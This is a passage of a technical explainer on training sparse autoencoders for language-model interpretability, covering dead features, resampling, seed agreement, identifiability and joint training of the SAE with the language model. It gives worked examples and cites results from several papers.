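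In the worked example with two neurons, feature 2 fired at 0.2 on a token that belonged to feature 1. The error was $(0.04, -0.12)$, so $d_2 \cdot e = -0.04$ and the slope was $0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18$. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 (far too high in practice) changes the feature's value on this token from 0.2 to −0.025, so it stops firing there. That is the right outcome for this token, but a feature dies if the same thing happens on every token where it fires.

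The gradients show why it stays dead:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} (\lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot e)\,\bar{x} & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z_i < 0, \end{cases} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\, e .$$

If $z_i$ is negative on every token, both gradients and the bias gradient are zero. A small change to the feature's weights then has no effect on the loss, even if the direction $d_i$ would greatly improve the reconstruction. Because the language model is frozen, its activations don't change either, so only a shift in the shared bias $b_d$ could revive the feature.

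Bricken and colleagues found that high learning rates, small batches and repetitive data, such as many tokens from the same passage, increase the number of dead features. The optimiser and the length of training also affect the number.

Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on how long it must go without firing. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead after 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues wait 12,500 steps, or about 102 million tokens. A feature with a one-in-10-million chance of firing on each token, independently of other tokens, has a 37% chance of not firing during the shorter period and almost no chance of not firing during the longer one.

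### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues revive dead features by giving them new weights, which they call resampling:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the features that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random activation vectors.
3. For each dead feature, draw one of these vectors with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
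4. Scale the chosen vector to length one and use it as the feature's decoder vector.
5. Use the same direction for the encoder row, but with 0.2 times the average length of the live features' rows. Set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's stored values for all the weights and biases that changed.

Squaring the loss concentrates the new features on the inputs that the SAE handles worst. If three inputs have losses of 1, 2 and 5, their probabilities of being picked are 3%, 13% and 83%. Without the square, they would be 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%.

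The factor of 0.2 makes the new features fire weakly at first. If the live rows have an average length of 1 and the chosen vector lies 10 units from $b_d$ in the new feature's direction, the feature's activation on that vector is 2 instead of 10. Training can then strengthen the feature if it helps. Bricken and colleagues consider this scaling and the new bias crucial for limiting interference with the rest of the SAE. Their procedure worked better than not resampling or resampling with ordinary random weights.

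Resampling dead features still causes sudden spikes in the loss, perhaps because the new features add too much to the reconstructions. With a bias of zero, a new feature fires on every token that has a positive match with its encoder row, so it adds a little of its direction to many reconstructions that were already good. New features can also duplicate each other, because resampling draws them from the same few bad inputs. If each copy fires at a fifth of full strength, five copies together rebuild the whole vector, but fifty produce ten times that vector until training reduces them.

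The optimiser may add to the disturbance. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, a first gradient $g$ after a reset gives

$$\frac{0.1\,g}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 3.2$$

for positive $g$, so the first step is about three times the normal size. At the start of training Adam corrects for this with a step counter. But common implementations keep one counter for a whole weight matrix, so the correction has long faded when a few rows start afresh.

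Bricken and colleagues report that resampling too often makes training diverge. This may be because each round of resampling starts before the SAE has recovered from the last one.

One remedy is to cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value after each resampling and raise it back over 1,000 steps. In informal tests on another one-layer transformer, this improved the loss recovered by dictionaries of 131,072 features, though the choice of resampling method mattered more. L0 jumped after each resampling, then fell to slightly above its earlier level.

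A lower learning rate throughout also helps. Bricken and colleagues found that, given enough steps, it led to lower loss and more interpretable features. Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate that converged was inversely proportional to the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary 16 times as large needs a rate about a quarter as high. On GPT-4 they also had to limit the size of the gradients to prevent divergence at higher learning rates.

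### An auxiliary loss

Resampling waits until features have died and then overwrites them. Gao and colleagues instead give dead features a gradient at every step. They take the error $e$ that the live features leave behind, and let the 512 dead features with the largest values before selection try to rebuild it. If $\hat{e}$ is their attempt, the total loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2 .$$

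A dead feature therefore moves towards whatever the SAE is missing, and becomes live once its value is large enough. This avoids abrupt changes to the weights and adds only about 10% to the computation.

The method suits TopK SAEs, where a dead feature can have a positive value that is never among the $K$ largest. In a ReLU SAE, a dead feature's value is negative on every token, so the extra loss also has to bypass the ReLU. Ghost grads, an earlier Anthropic method that Gao and colleagues describe as similar, replaced the ReLU with an exponential function for dead features.

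Gao and colleagues also start each encoder row in the same direction as its decoder vector, then let the two diverge during training. If the two directions start out unrelated, the feature fires on tokens that its decoder vector doesn't help reconstruct, and the penalty or the competition soon stops it from firing. With both measures, only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature SAE were dead.

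The ReLU SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison, with an L1 penalty, generally had as few dead features as the TopK ones, or fewer, so the contrast between 90% and 7% does not show that the auxiliary loss beats resampling. These ReLU SAEs used resampling four times on GPT-2 Small but not at all on GPT-4, where $\lambda$ instead rose gradually over the first 5% of training. The slope above suggests that this works because, while $\lambda$ is small, a feature needs to explain very little of the error to survive, which gives it time to find a useful direction.

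Resampling doesn't always fix dead features. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Gated SAEs with 32,768 features on the MLP output of Pythia-1B and resampled every 12,500 steps. At an L0 of 64, about 74% of the features were dead. An SAE that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, positive or negative, had almost none.

### Features that almost never fire

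Counting dead features misses features that fire, but too rarely to be useful. Bricken and colleagues looked for these by plotting each feature's firing frequency on a logarithmic scale. In run A/16, the plot has one peak near one token in 100,000 and another near one in 10 million. They found almost all the features in the more active group interpretable and almost none in the less active group, which they named the *ultralow density cluster*.

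In small experiments the two groups often separated perfectly. They overlapped in large dictionaries with a large L1 coefficient, but the encoder bias and the dot product between a feature's encoder row and decoder vector still distinguished them. Longer training left more of the rare features dead.

Bricken and colleagues suspect that the cluster is an artefact of training and not a property of the transformer. In Neel Nanda's replication, the cluster held more than half of all features, and these had nearly the same encoder direction. When he trained another SAE with a different random seed, its rare features had that direction too. An accident of the starting weights would not recur across seeds, so the direction might instead reflect something real in the activations.

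But a training artefact can also recur across seeds. Whenever a feature fires, the L1 penalty pushes its encoder row away from $\bar{x}$. If the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, its encoder row therefore drifts away from the average $\bar{x}$ over the tokens that activate it. If the centred activations do not average to zero, these drifts share a component that depends on the data and not on the seed. This alone could give thousands of dying features similar encoder rows. This is a conjecture, and a first test would be to compare the shared direction with the average activation.

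Gao and colleagues saw no such cluster, and the logarithm of their features' firing rates roughly followed a bell curve. This is only weak evidence against the cluster being real, because their auxiliary loss acts on any feature that stays silent for 10 million tokens, and so tends to remove the features that would form the cluster.

### Do two runs find the same features?

To compare two SAEs trained on the same activations and differing only in random seed, we have to decide which feature in one corresponds to which in the other. The simplest rule matches each feature to its most similar counterpart, as Bricken and colleagues did for their two transformers, but it can match several features to the same one. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

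| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

With these made-up cosine similarities, A1 and A2 are both most similar to B1, and their best matches average 0.875. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which lowers the average to 0.825. One-to-one matching is stricter because features with no counterpart of their own reduce the score.

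In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose matched features between SAEs trained with different random seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

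A feature that appears in only one run can still be real, because two incomplete lists of a model's features can differ without either being wrong. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that if two SAEs propose different mechanisms for the same model, they cannot both be correct, which seems too strong. If each run found a random 131,072 of the model's true features, every feature would be real, and the runs would differ because the dictionaries are too small. A 30% overlap would then imply about 437,000 true features in total. The real number would be higher, because common features are more likely to turn up in both runs.

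The other possibility is that the activations have several equally good decompositions. The runs would then disagree because they found different ones, and a larger dictionary would not make them agree. The 30% figure is consistent with both explanations.

Agreement between two runs doesn't prove that a feature is real either, because the same loss distorts both. The rare features in Nanda's replication agreed across seeds, but that did not establish what they were.

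### Identifiable SAEs

A statistical model is identifiable if enough data determine its parameters. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs produce the same dictionary and the same active features on each token, apart from the order and sign of the features. Runs that produce the same dictionary can still differ in which features are active on a token.

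Two encoders trained with a TopK loss could represent the same point with different features. Suppose a dictionary in the plane contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal $(0.71, 0.71)$, with two features active at a time. The point $(2,1)$ is 2 times the first feature plus 1 times the second, but also 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the diagonal. The TopK loss is the same for both combinations, while an L1 penalty is lower for the second, which has a norm of 2.41 instead of 3. This may be part of the reason why L1-penalised SAEs agreed more in the experiments of Paulo and Belrose.

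To rule out such ambiguity, compressed sensing requires that reconstruction nearly preserve the length of every sparse code $z$:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert_2^2 \le \lVert W_d z \rVert_2^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert_2^2 .$$

For two features whose directions have a cosine of $c$, the smallest possible $\delta$ is $|c|$, so the condition requires features to be close to perpendicular. A large dictionary has too many combinations to check, so the paper requires the condition only for the combined active features of any two tokens that occur in the data. It proves that two SAEs that satisfy this requirement and reconstruct well must nearly agree, provided the features appear in varied enough combinations. The proof does not cover a feature that fires only when another does, as "labrador" would with "dog".

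The paper tests three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one after another. The first lets activations be negative, so one feature can cover two opposite directions. The second adds a penalty that pushes features competing on the same token towards right angles to each other. The third replaces the one-step encoder with the five-step version described earlier. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and the real data from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. On Pythia, 40 of the 4,096 features were active per token.

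| SAE | Dictionary similarity, synthetic | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Overlap of active features, synthetic | Overlap of active features, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.813 | 0.113 | 0.398 |
| With negative activations | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| With the angle penalty too | 0.933 | 0.858 | 0.487 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder too | 0.999 | 0.797 | 0.997 | 0.375 |

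Dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity between two runs' features after matching them one-to-one. Overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. On Pythia, two TopK runs with an overlap of 0.398 share roughly 23 of the 40 features active on a token, and two with an overlap of 0.631 share about 31.

The five-step encoder solves the synthetic problem almost perfectly. On real activations, it has the best reconstruction but the least agreement between training runs. The paper attributes this disagreement to optimisation, arguing that the encoder is powerful enough but training does not find the same solution each time. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations have no unique sparse decomposition. The synthetic data had one by construction, so success on that data does not show which explanation is correct.

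More agreement between runs did not make the features more useful. All four SAEs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 at predicting known properties of text from a few features. On a test of removing accidental correlations, plain TopK scored highest (0.381) and the five-step version scored lowest (0.293).

### Combining several runs

If each run finds a different subset of the features, one can keep all the runs and combine them. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes two ways to do this. *Naive bagging* trains several SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions. *Boosting* trains SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and sums their reconstructions. Either ensemble is equivalent to one SAE whose dictionary concatenates the separate dictionaries.

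Bagging makes the combined dictionary more stable, even if the individual runs are no more stable. If each run independently has a 30% chance of finding a given feature, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight runs finds it, so two such ensembles will usually both contain it. But averaging dilutes a feature that only one of the eight SAEs has. The average contains an eighth of its strength, and 77% of the squared error along its direction remains.

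Boosting avoids both the dilution and much of the duplication. With an L1 penalty, this happens because shrinkage leaves $\lambda/2$ of every isolated feature in the error, which is too weak for the next SAE to lower its loss by learning the feature again at the same $\lambda$. That SAE can use its dictionary for stronger features that the first one missed. For the same reason, features weaker than $\lambda/2$ stay missing no matter how many rounds follow.

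Gadgil and colleagues tested ensembles of SAEs on the residual streams of a one-layer model (using ReLU SAEs), Pythia-160M (TopK) and Gemma 2 2B (JumpReLU). They compared each ensemble with a single SAE that had the same total number of features and similar sparsity. They report that ensembles can reconstruct activations better, give more similar features from run to run, and do better at detecting concepts and removing spurious correlations. However, an ensemble doesn't settle whether the decomposition is unique, because if the activations allow several decompositions, it collects features from all of them.

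### A collapse and its diagnosis

An entire training run can also fail. Wieciech and colleagues saw this with their sign-aware variant of the Gated SAE, in which a feature can be positive or negative and stays off while its gate value lies between two learned thresholds. Training was stable at five of the six places they tested in two models. At the sixth, the residual stream in the middle of SmolLM3-3B, reconstruction collapsed. With 32,768 features and an L0 of 64, the share of variance explained averaged −0.006, slightly worse than always outputting the average activation. Every other design explained at least 99% of the variance.

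To find the cause, Wieciech and colleagues examined the training histories of all their runs at this site and did 12 new runs. In the main runs, they had kept the thresholds fixed for the first 80,000 steps. The loss typically rose sharply within about eight steps after the thresholds were released. The new runs collapsed whether the thresholds were free from the start or from step 40,000 or 80,000, and changing the weight of the gate's own loss term did not prevent the collapse.

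Results did differ depending on whether dead features' thresholds were reset. Dead features received new weights at regular intervals, as in Bricken and colleagues' work, but by default they kept their old thresholds. In some runs, the thresholds were reset too. The table combines the runs at this site, which also differed in length and starting thresholds. "Degraded" means a lasting rise in the loss that fell short of collapse.

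| SAE | Threshold resets | Collapsed | Degraded | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-aware, 32,768 features | No | 64 | 0 | 20 |
| Sign-aware, 32,768 features | Yes | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Sign-aware, 16,384 features | No | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Sign-aware, 16,384 features | Yes | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Ordinary Gated SAE, 32,768 features | Not applicable | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The records for the 16 larger SAEs with resets cover at most half the usual training length, so those SAEs might have collapsed later. Among the smaller SAEs, 48 of the 56 stable runs lasted the full 450,000 steps.

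The fix resembles the step in the 2023 resampling procedure that sets a revived feature's encoder bias to zero, since that bias acts as the feature's threshold. It is harder to explain why the runs with resets showed no early rise in the loss. The thresholds kept their starting values until they were released, so resetting them before then should have changed nothing, and the next resampling was not due until 7,500 steps after the release. Wieciech and colleagues recommend resets together with small starting thresholds, but have not yet varied dictionary size, starting thresholds and resets independently.

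## Training the dictionary and the language model together

In all the runs described so far, the language model's weights were fixed, so a failed SAE could not harm the model. In joint training, the SAE's loss also changes those weights. This is meant to make the model's activations easier to decompose, but training could instead lower the SAE's loss without achieving that, for example by making the activations very small.

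### The joint loss

Write $\theta$ for the language model's weights and $\phi$ for the SAE's. Averaged over tokens, the joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \alpha\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1\Big).$$

The first term is the model's prediction loss (cross-entropy), and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the SAE's loss. The activation vector $x$ depends on $\theta$, while $f$ and $\hat{x}$ depend on both sets of weights. Because Adam rescales each weight's gradient, $\alpha$ mainly controls how strongly the SAE's loss changes the model and has little effect on how fast the SAE learns.

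If the gradient of the SAE's loss stops at $x$, training the SAE and the language model at the same time is not joint training. The SAE is fitted to activations that change as the model trains, but the model learns exactly what it would have learned without an SAE.

In the two-neuron example from earlier, $x = (3,1)$, $\lambda = 0.1$, and features 1 and 2 were active. If the gradient continues into the model, the L1 term contributes $\lambda$ times the sum of the active features' encoder rows to the gradient at $x$, which is $0.1 \cdot (1.2, 0.4) = (0.12, 0.04)$. The squared error contributes $(0.016, -0.048)$. The total is $(0.136, -0.008)$, so a training step lowers the first neuron's activation and hardly changes the second's. The token's one true feature lies along the first neuron, so the SAE's loss weakens the feature the SAE has found.

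In this design, the SAE reads $x$ without changing it, so later layers still receive the real $x$. The alternative is to insert the SAE into the model, so that later layers receive $\hat{x}$. The prediction loss then trains the SAE too, and the model can't use anything in $x$ that the features leave out.

Two other methods also involve both networks, but each trains only one of them at a time:

| Method | SAE weights | Model weights | Training loss |
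|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Trained | Fixed | Reconstruction and sparsity |
| End-to-end SAE | Trained | Fixed | Match to the model's output, and sparsity |
| Adapting the model to the SAE | Fixed | Small changes | Match to the model's original output |
| Joint training | Trained | Trained | Prediction, reconstruction and sparsity |

Levinson's MetaSAEs belong with the first row, since they train two dictionaries together but leave the language model fixed.

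### Training the SAE on the model's output

Squared error treats every direction in the activation space alike, whether or not later layers use it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced it with a measure of what the model does. They insert the SAE's output into the fixed model and run the remaining layers. If $y$ is now the model's original distribution over next tokens and $\hat{y}$ the distribution with the SAE inserted, the loss is

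$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\lVert f\rVert_1 ,$$

where the KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and $n$ is the width of the activation vector.

An SAE trained with this loss could produce the right predictions while making the later layers compute them differently from the original model. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which adds the squared difference between the original and new activations at each later layer. It still has no reconstruction term at the layer where the SAE sits.

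They trained SAEs of 46,080 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, using about 410 million tokens. These three, from layer 6, raise the model's loss by similar amounts:

| SAE | L0 | Live features | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needs fewer than half as many active features as the ordinary one for the same result. For L0 from 50 to 300, both new versions increased the model's loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same L0. Training them took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary SAE twice the data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably narrow the gap.

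With the plain end-to-end loss, activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, and the features were not robust across random seeds. Including later layers in the loss brought the activations close to those of the ordinary SAE, and the features were at least as interpretable. This version seems the better choice for studying how the original model reaches its predictions.

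End-to-end SAEs also had less similar decoder vectors than ordinary SAEs. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was 0.166 lower with the plain loss and 0.04 lower with the second version. Some feature splitting may therefore reflect differences that matter for squared error but not for prediction.

On the hidden vector $x$ of an MLP layer, an end-to-end SAE could also ignore the directions that $W_{\text{down}}$ discards.

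### Adapting the model to a finished SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) instead inserted a finished SAE into the model and trained the model to work with the SAE's reconstruction.

The language model was fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so the layer computes $W_0 x + ABx$. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix and a rank of 64, $A$ and $B$ together have 256,000 weights, compared with 4 million in $W_0$. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE.

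On Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, this method closed 30% to 55% of the gap between the model's loss with the SAE and its original loss, after only 15 million tokens of training. Chen and colleagues tested it on models of up to 27 billion parameters, and it worked better on larger ones.

On Gemma-2-2B, whose original loss was 2.476, an ordinary TopK SAE reached a loss of 2.60 after 59 hours and never got to 2.59. An end-to-end SAE reached 2.60 after 37 hours and 2.57 after 243. When the language model was adapted with LoRA to a partly trained TopK SAE, the loss reached 2.57 after 12 hours of training in total, and about 2.55 with longer training. On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapted model improved faster at first, but the end-to-end SAE reached a lower final loss.

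Adaptation helped most when several SAEs were in the model at once, with each one's errors feeding into the next. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. This helps with tracing circuits, because earlier work had to add uninterpreted error terms to keep the model working.

Adapting the language model can lower the loss without improving the SAE's features. For SAEs with learned thresholds, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, since changes to earlier layers could have altered its sparsity. The features and their activations on a given text therefore stayed the same, and only the model's use of them changed. Circuits traced afterwards are those of the adapted model rather than the original.

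Chen and colleagues estimate that their method is about 10 million times faster than training a model and SAEs together. They compare 15 million tokens with the 6 trillion used to train Gemma-2-2B, then multiply the ratio by the share of weights that LoRA trains (3%). This overstates the speedup, because training 3% of the weights still requires running the whole model, and because they assume that joint training has to start from scratch. Fine-tuning a finished model jointly with an SAE would avoid most of that computation.

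### Why the activations shrink

Neither of these methods rewards a model for making its activations smaller. The joint loss does. A ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any $c > 0$, so we can multiply $W_{\text{up}}$ and $b_{\text{up}}$ by $c$ and divide $W_{\text{down}}$ by $c$:

$$\frac{W_{\text{down}}}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(c\,W_{\text{up}}\,r + c\,b_{\text{up}}\big) + b_{\text{down}} = W_{\text{down}}\,x + b_{\text{down}} .$$

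The layer's output is the same, and so are all the model's predictions. But the hidden vector is now $cx$. The SAE can follow by multiplying its two biases by $c$, which turns $f$ into $cf$ and $\hat{x}$ into $c\hat{x}$. Its loss becomes

$$c^2\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + c\,\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1 .$$

In the two-neuron example, the squared error was 0.016 and the L1 term was 0.2. With $c = 0.1$, they become 0.00016 and 0.02. The SAE's loss falls by 91%, from 0.216 to about 0.020, although the same features fire on the same tokens and the model predicts the same text.

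Both loss terms keep falling as $c$ falls, so training always favours a smaller $c$. Requiring decoder vectors to have unit length prevents a similar rescaling inside the SAE, but not this one, which happens in the language model.

If this only changed the units, we could undo it after training. But the right $\lambda$ depends on the size of the activations, so shrinking them has the same effect as raising the L1 coefficient from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/c$. Take a single true feature of strength 2, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The best SAE then gives the following results:

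| c | Strength after rescaling | Best feature activation | Share of strength kept | SAE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.95 | 97.5% | 0.1975 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 75% | 0.0175 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 17% | 0.0035 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0% | 0.0004 |

The SAE in the last row has the lowest loss in the table, but its only feature is off. When the model is fixed, shrinkage reduces such a feature by a constant $\lambda/2$. Under joint training, the model can keep reducing the feature's strength until it reaches $\lambda/2$, and shrinkage then removes it entirely. Judged by training loss alone, the run would appear to be going well.

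In practice, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, could slow the growth of $W_{\text{down}}$. A small $\alpha$ or a short run also limits how far the weights move, but none of these removes the incentive.

The identity is exact for ReLU layers. It fails for GELU, the smooth activation function in GPT-2 and Pythia, though it holds approximately for inputs far from zero. Many recent models use gated MLP layers, which multiply two linear maps of the input, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity. Scaling the other map by $c$ scales the hidden vector by exactly $c$, so these layers have the same loophole.

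The residual stream is even easier to shrink, because layers usually normalise it before using it, which removes its overall scale. If every output added to the stream becomes ten times smaller, the predictions hardly change, and no later weights have to grow to compensate.

### Normalising the SAE's loss

One remedy is to measure the SAE's loss relative to the size of the activations. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* argues for separating the size of the input from the SAE's losses in fixed models, to reduce shrinkage and make the L1 term comparable between layers. In joint training, whether this works depends on the details of the normalisation.

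Lai uses a partial version in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, a 2025 forum post that describes an experiment in joint training. To prevent the model's activations from shrinking, it divides the reconstruction loss by the length of the activation vector and leaves the sparsity loss as it is. The two losses derive from those of Bricken and colleagues, who use squared error. Squared error scales as $c^2$ and length as $c$, so their ratio still scales as $c$. For $c = 0.1$, each term is multiplied by the following factor:

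| Term | No normalisation | Error divided by length | Both terms fully normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sparsity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Under Lai's formula, shrinking the activations therefore still lowers the loss. But the two terms now fall together and the balance between them stays the same, so the worst consequence, the SAE losing its features, would not occur.

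Removing the incentive takes a loss such as

$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert f\rVert_1}{\lVert x\rVert_2},$$

in which $c$ cancels from both terms. The gradient has to pass through the denominators as well. If the code treats the lengths as constants, which is common for normalising factors, the loss has the same value at every scale but its gradient still pushes the activations down.

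Even with this version, the model could lower both terms by setting one spare neuron to a large constant on every token and cancelling its effect through $b_{\text{down}}$. The SAE's decoder bias would absorb the constant without adding to the L1 penalty, while $\lVert x\rVert_2$ would grow. Dividing by the typical distance from the average activation, instead of by the length, prevents this.

The scaling factor can also differ between neurons. A neuron with tiny activations and large outgoing weights matters as much to the model as before, but its errors barely count in the SAE's loss, whatever the overall normalisation. A loss that measures everything after $W_{\text{down}}$ would avoid this:

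$$\lVert W_{\text{down}}(x-\hat{x})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{\text{down}}\,d_i\rVert_2 .$$

Rescaling any neuron changes $x$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ in opposite ways, so neither loss term changes if the decoder vectors are rescaled to match. The SAE would then reconstruct the layer's output from its hidden vector. This follows from the algebra but would need testing. The output could also still shrink along with the rest of the residual stream.

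Even with the scale fixed, the model can lower the joint loss by no longer representing some features. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.1$ and a true feature has strength 2. Each occurrence adds about $0.1 \cdot 0.1975 \approx 0.02$ to the joint loss if the SAE has learned the feature, and $0.1 \cdot 4 = 0.4$ if it hasn't. Dropping the feature removes this penalty, which lowers the joint loss unless the feature reduces the prediction loss by more than the penalty. The penalty is about 20 times as large when the feature is missing from the dictionary, so the model is more likely to lose features that the SAE hasn't learned. Reconstruction can then improve because the model has become simpler, rather than because the SAE explains more of it.

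### A moving target

When the language model is fixed, the distribution of activations used to train the SAE is also fixed. In joint training, each update to the model changes that distribution, and each update to the SAE changes the model's loss.

Shrinking the model's activations can stop features from firing. In the two-neuron SAE, feature 1 has an encoder bias of −0.2 and fires at $2 - 0.2 = 1.8$. If the model scales its activations by 0.1 before the SAE adjusts its biases, the feature's value becomes $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$, and it stops firing. Training the model can also revive dead features, because their inputs change. But resampling dead features in the usual way would cause loss spikes that also affect the language model.

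A report of instability comes from a related setting, in which two SAEs train at once around a fixed MLP layer. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to find out which features in the layer's input produce which features in its output. They place one SAE on the input $r$ and another on the output $y$. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes $J_{ij}$, each of which gives the change in output feature $i$ per unit change in input feature $j$. The loss penalises these slopes:

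$$\lVert r-\hat{r}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| .$$

Here both SAEs use TopK with $k$ active features, so the L1 penalty applies to the connections between features rather than to the features themselves.

Farnik and colleagues initially chained the two SAEs. The first SAE reconstructed the input, the MLP layer processed the reconstruction $\hat{r}$, and the second SAE trained on the layer's output. The second SAE's training data therefore changed whenever the first SAE did, and it contained nothing meaningful at the start of training because the first SAE had not yet learned to produce meaningful reconstructions. The Jacobian penalty also made the first SAE less stable, because it depends on both SAEs.

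Farnik and colleagues passed the real input $r$ through the MLP layer, so that both SAEs trained on the model's own activations, which did not depend on how good either SAE was. They think this is also more faithful to the model.

Only half of this solution works for joint training. If the SAE sits beside the model, as in the loss above, a poor SAE early in training can't corrupt the activations that later layers receive. But the SAE's data will still change as the model learns, because the method is meant to change the model. Sensible precautions would be to train the SAE alone at first, before letting its loss reach the model, to update the SAE several times for each update of the model, and to raise $\alpha$ gradually. Farnik and colleagues similarly raised the weight of their Jacobian penalty over the first 5% of training.

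The Jacobian method worked well once the training was stable. With about 32,000 features on each side, there are about a billion slopes per token, too many to compute in practice. But only 32 features are active on each side, so at most $32^2 = 1{,}024$ slopes can be nonzero. For a simple MLP layer, an exact formula gives these slopes with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE.

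On Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes, while reconstruction got only slightly worse and automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. Stronger penalties mainly damaged the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Slopes describe only small changes, but they also predicted the effects of larger ones well. When the researchers lowered an input feature by 1 (a typical activation was 2.5), the slope predicted the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of feature pairs.

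The slopes were also much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights. Heap and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores often don't differ between the two, so the difference in sparsity is better evidence than those scores that the method picks up something the model has learned. The slopes also show which inputs a feature depends on, which is hard to trace with an SAE on $x$.

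### The Shakespeare experiment

Lai's experiment trains the language model and the SAEs together. The model is a small character-level GPT-2 with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, trained on the works of Shakespeare. SAEs are placed at five points in the residual stream, before the first block and after each block. The training objective adds their losses, normalised as described above, to the model's prediction loss. The target is about 10 active features per token.

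After training, Lai discarded these SAEs and trained new ones on both the regularised models and models trained without an SAE. This was a sensible control, because an SAE trained alongside a model might fit it unusually well. A reader asked whether the original SAEs would therefore look more interpretable than they were. Lai replied that they were quite good, but that only new SAEs could show that the model's own weights had changed.

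The comparison covers ten independently trained pairs of models, with a range of SAE settings for each. At an L0 of about 50, replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the prediction loss less on average in the regularised models at every layer, but at layer 3 regularisation sometimes made the results worse. When SAEs replaced the activations at all five places at once, the regularised models again did better for the same total number of active features.

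The regularised models predicted text slightly better than the others, although coefficients that were too large made the models worse. Lai suggests that the extra terms may have reduced overfitting, since the models were trained on a small dataset many times over. A large language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it may not get this benefit.

The incentive to shrink the activations is unlikely to explain the main result, because the increase in prediction loss does not depend on their units and a sweep over SAE settings can compensate for a change of scale.

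The level of sparsity is a bigger weakness. The residual stream has only 64 dimensions, so a code with 50 active features uses almost as many numbers as the vector it describes. An improvement at that level is weak evidence about the sparse codes that make SAEs useful, and results near the training target of 10 would be more relevant. Regularisation may also have concentrated the activations in fewer dimensions, which would improve the results of any compression method, including principal component analysis. Comparing the SAE's gain with that of principal component analysis would show whether the gain has anything to do with sparse features.

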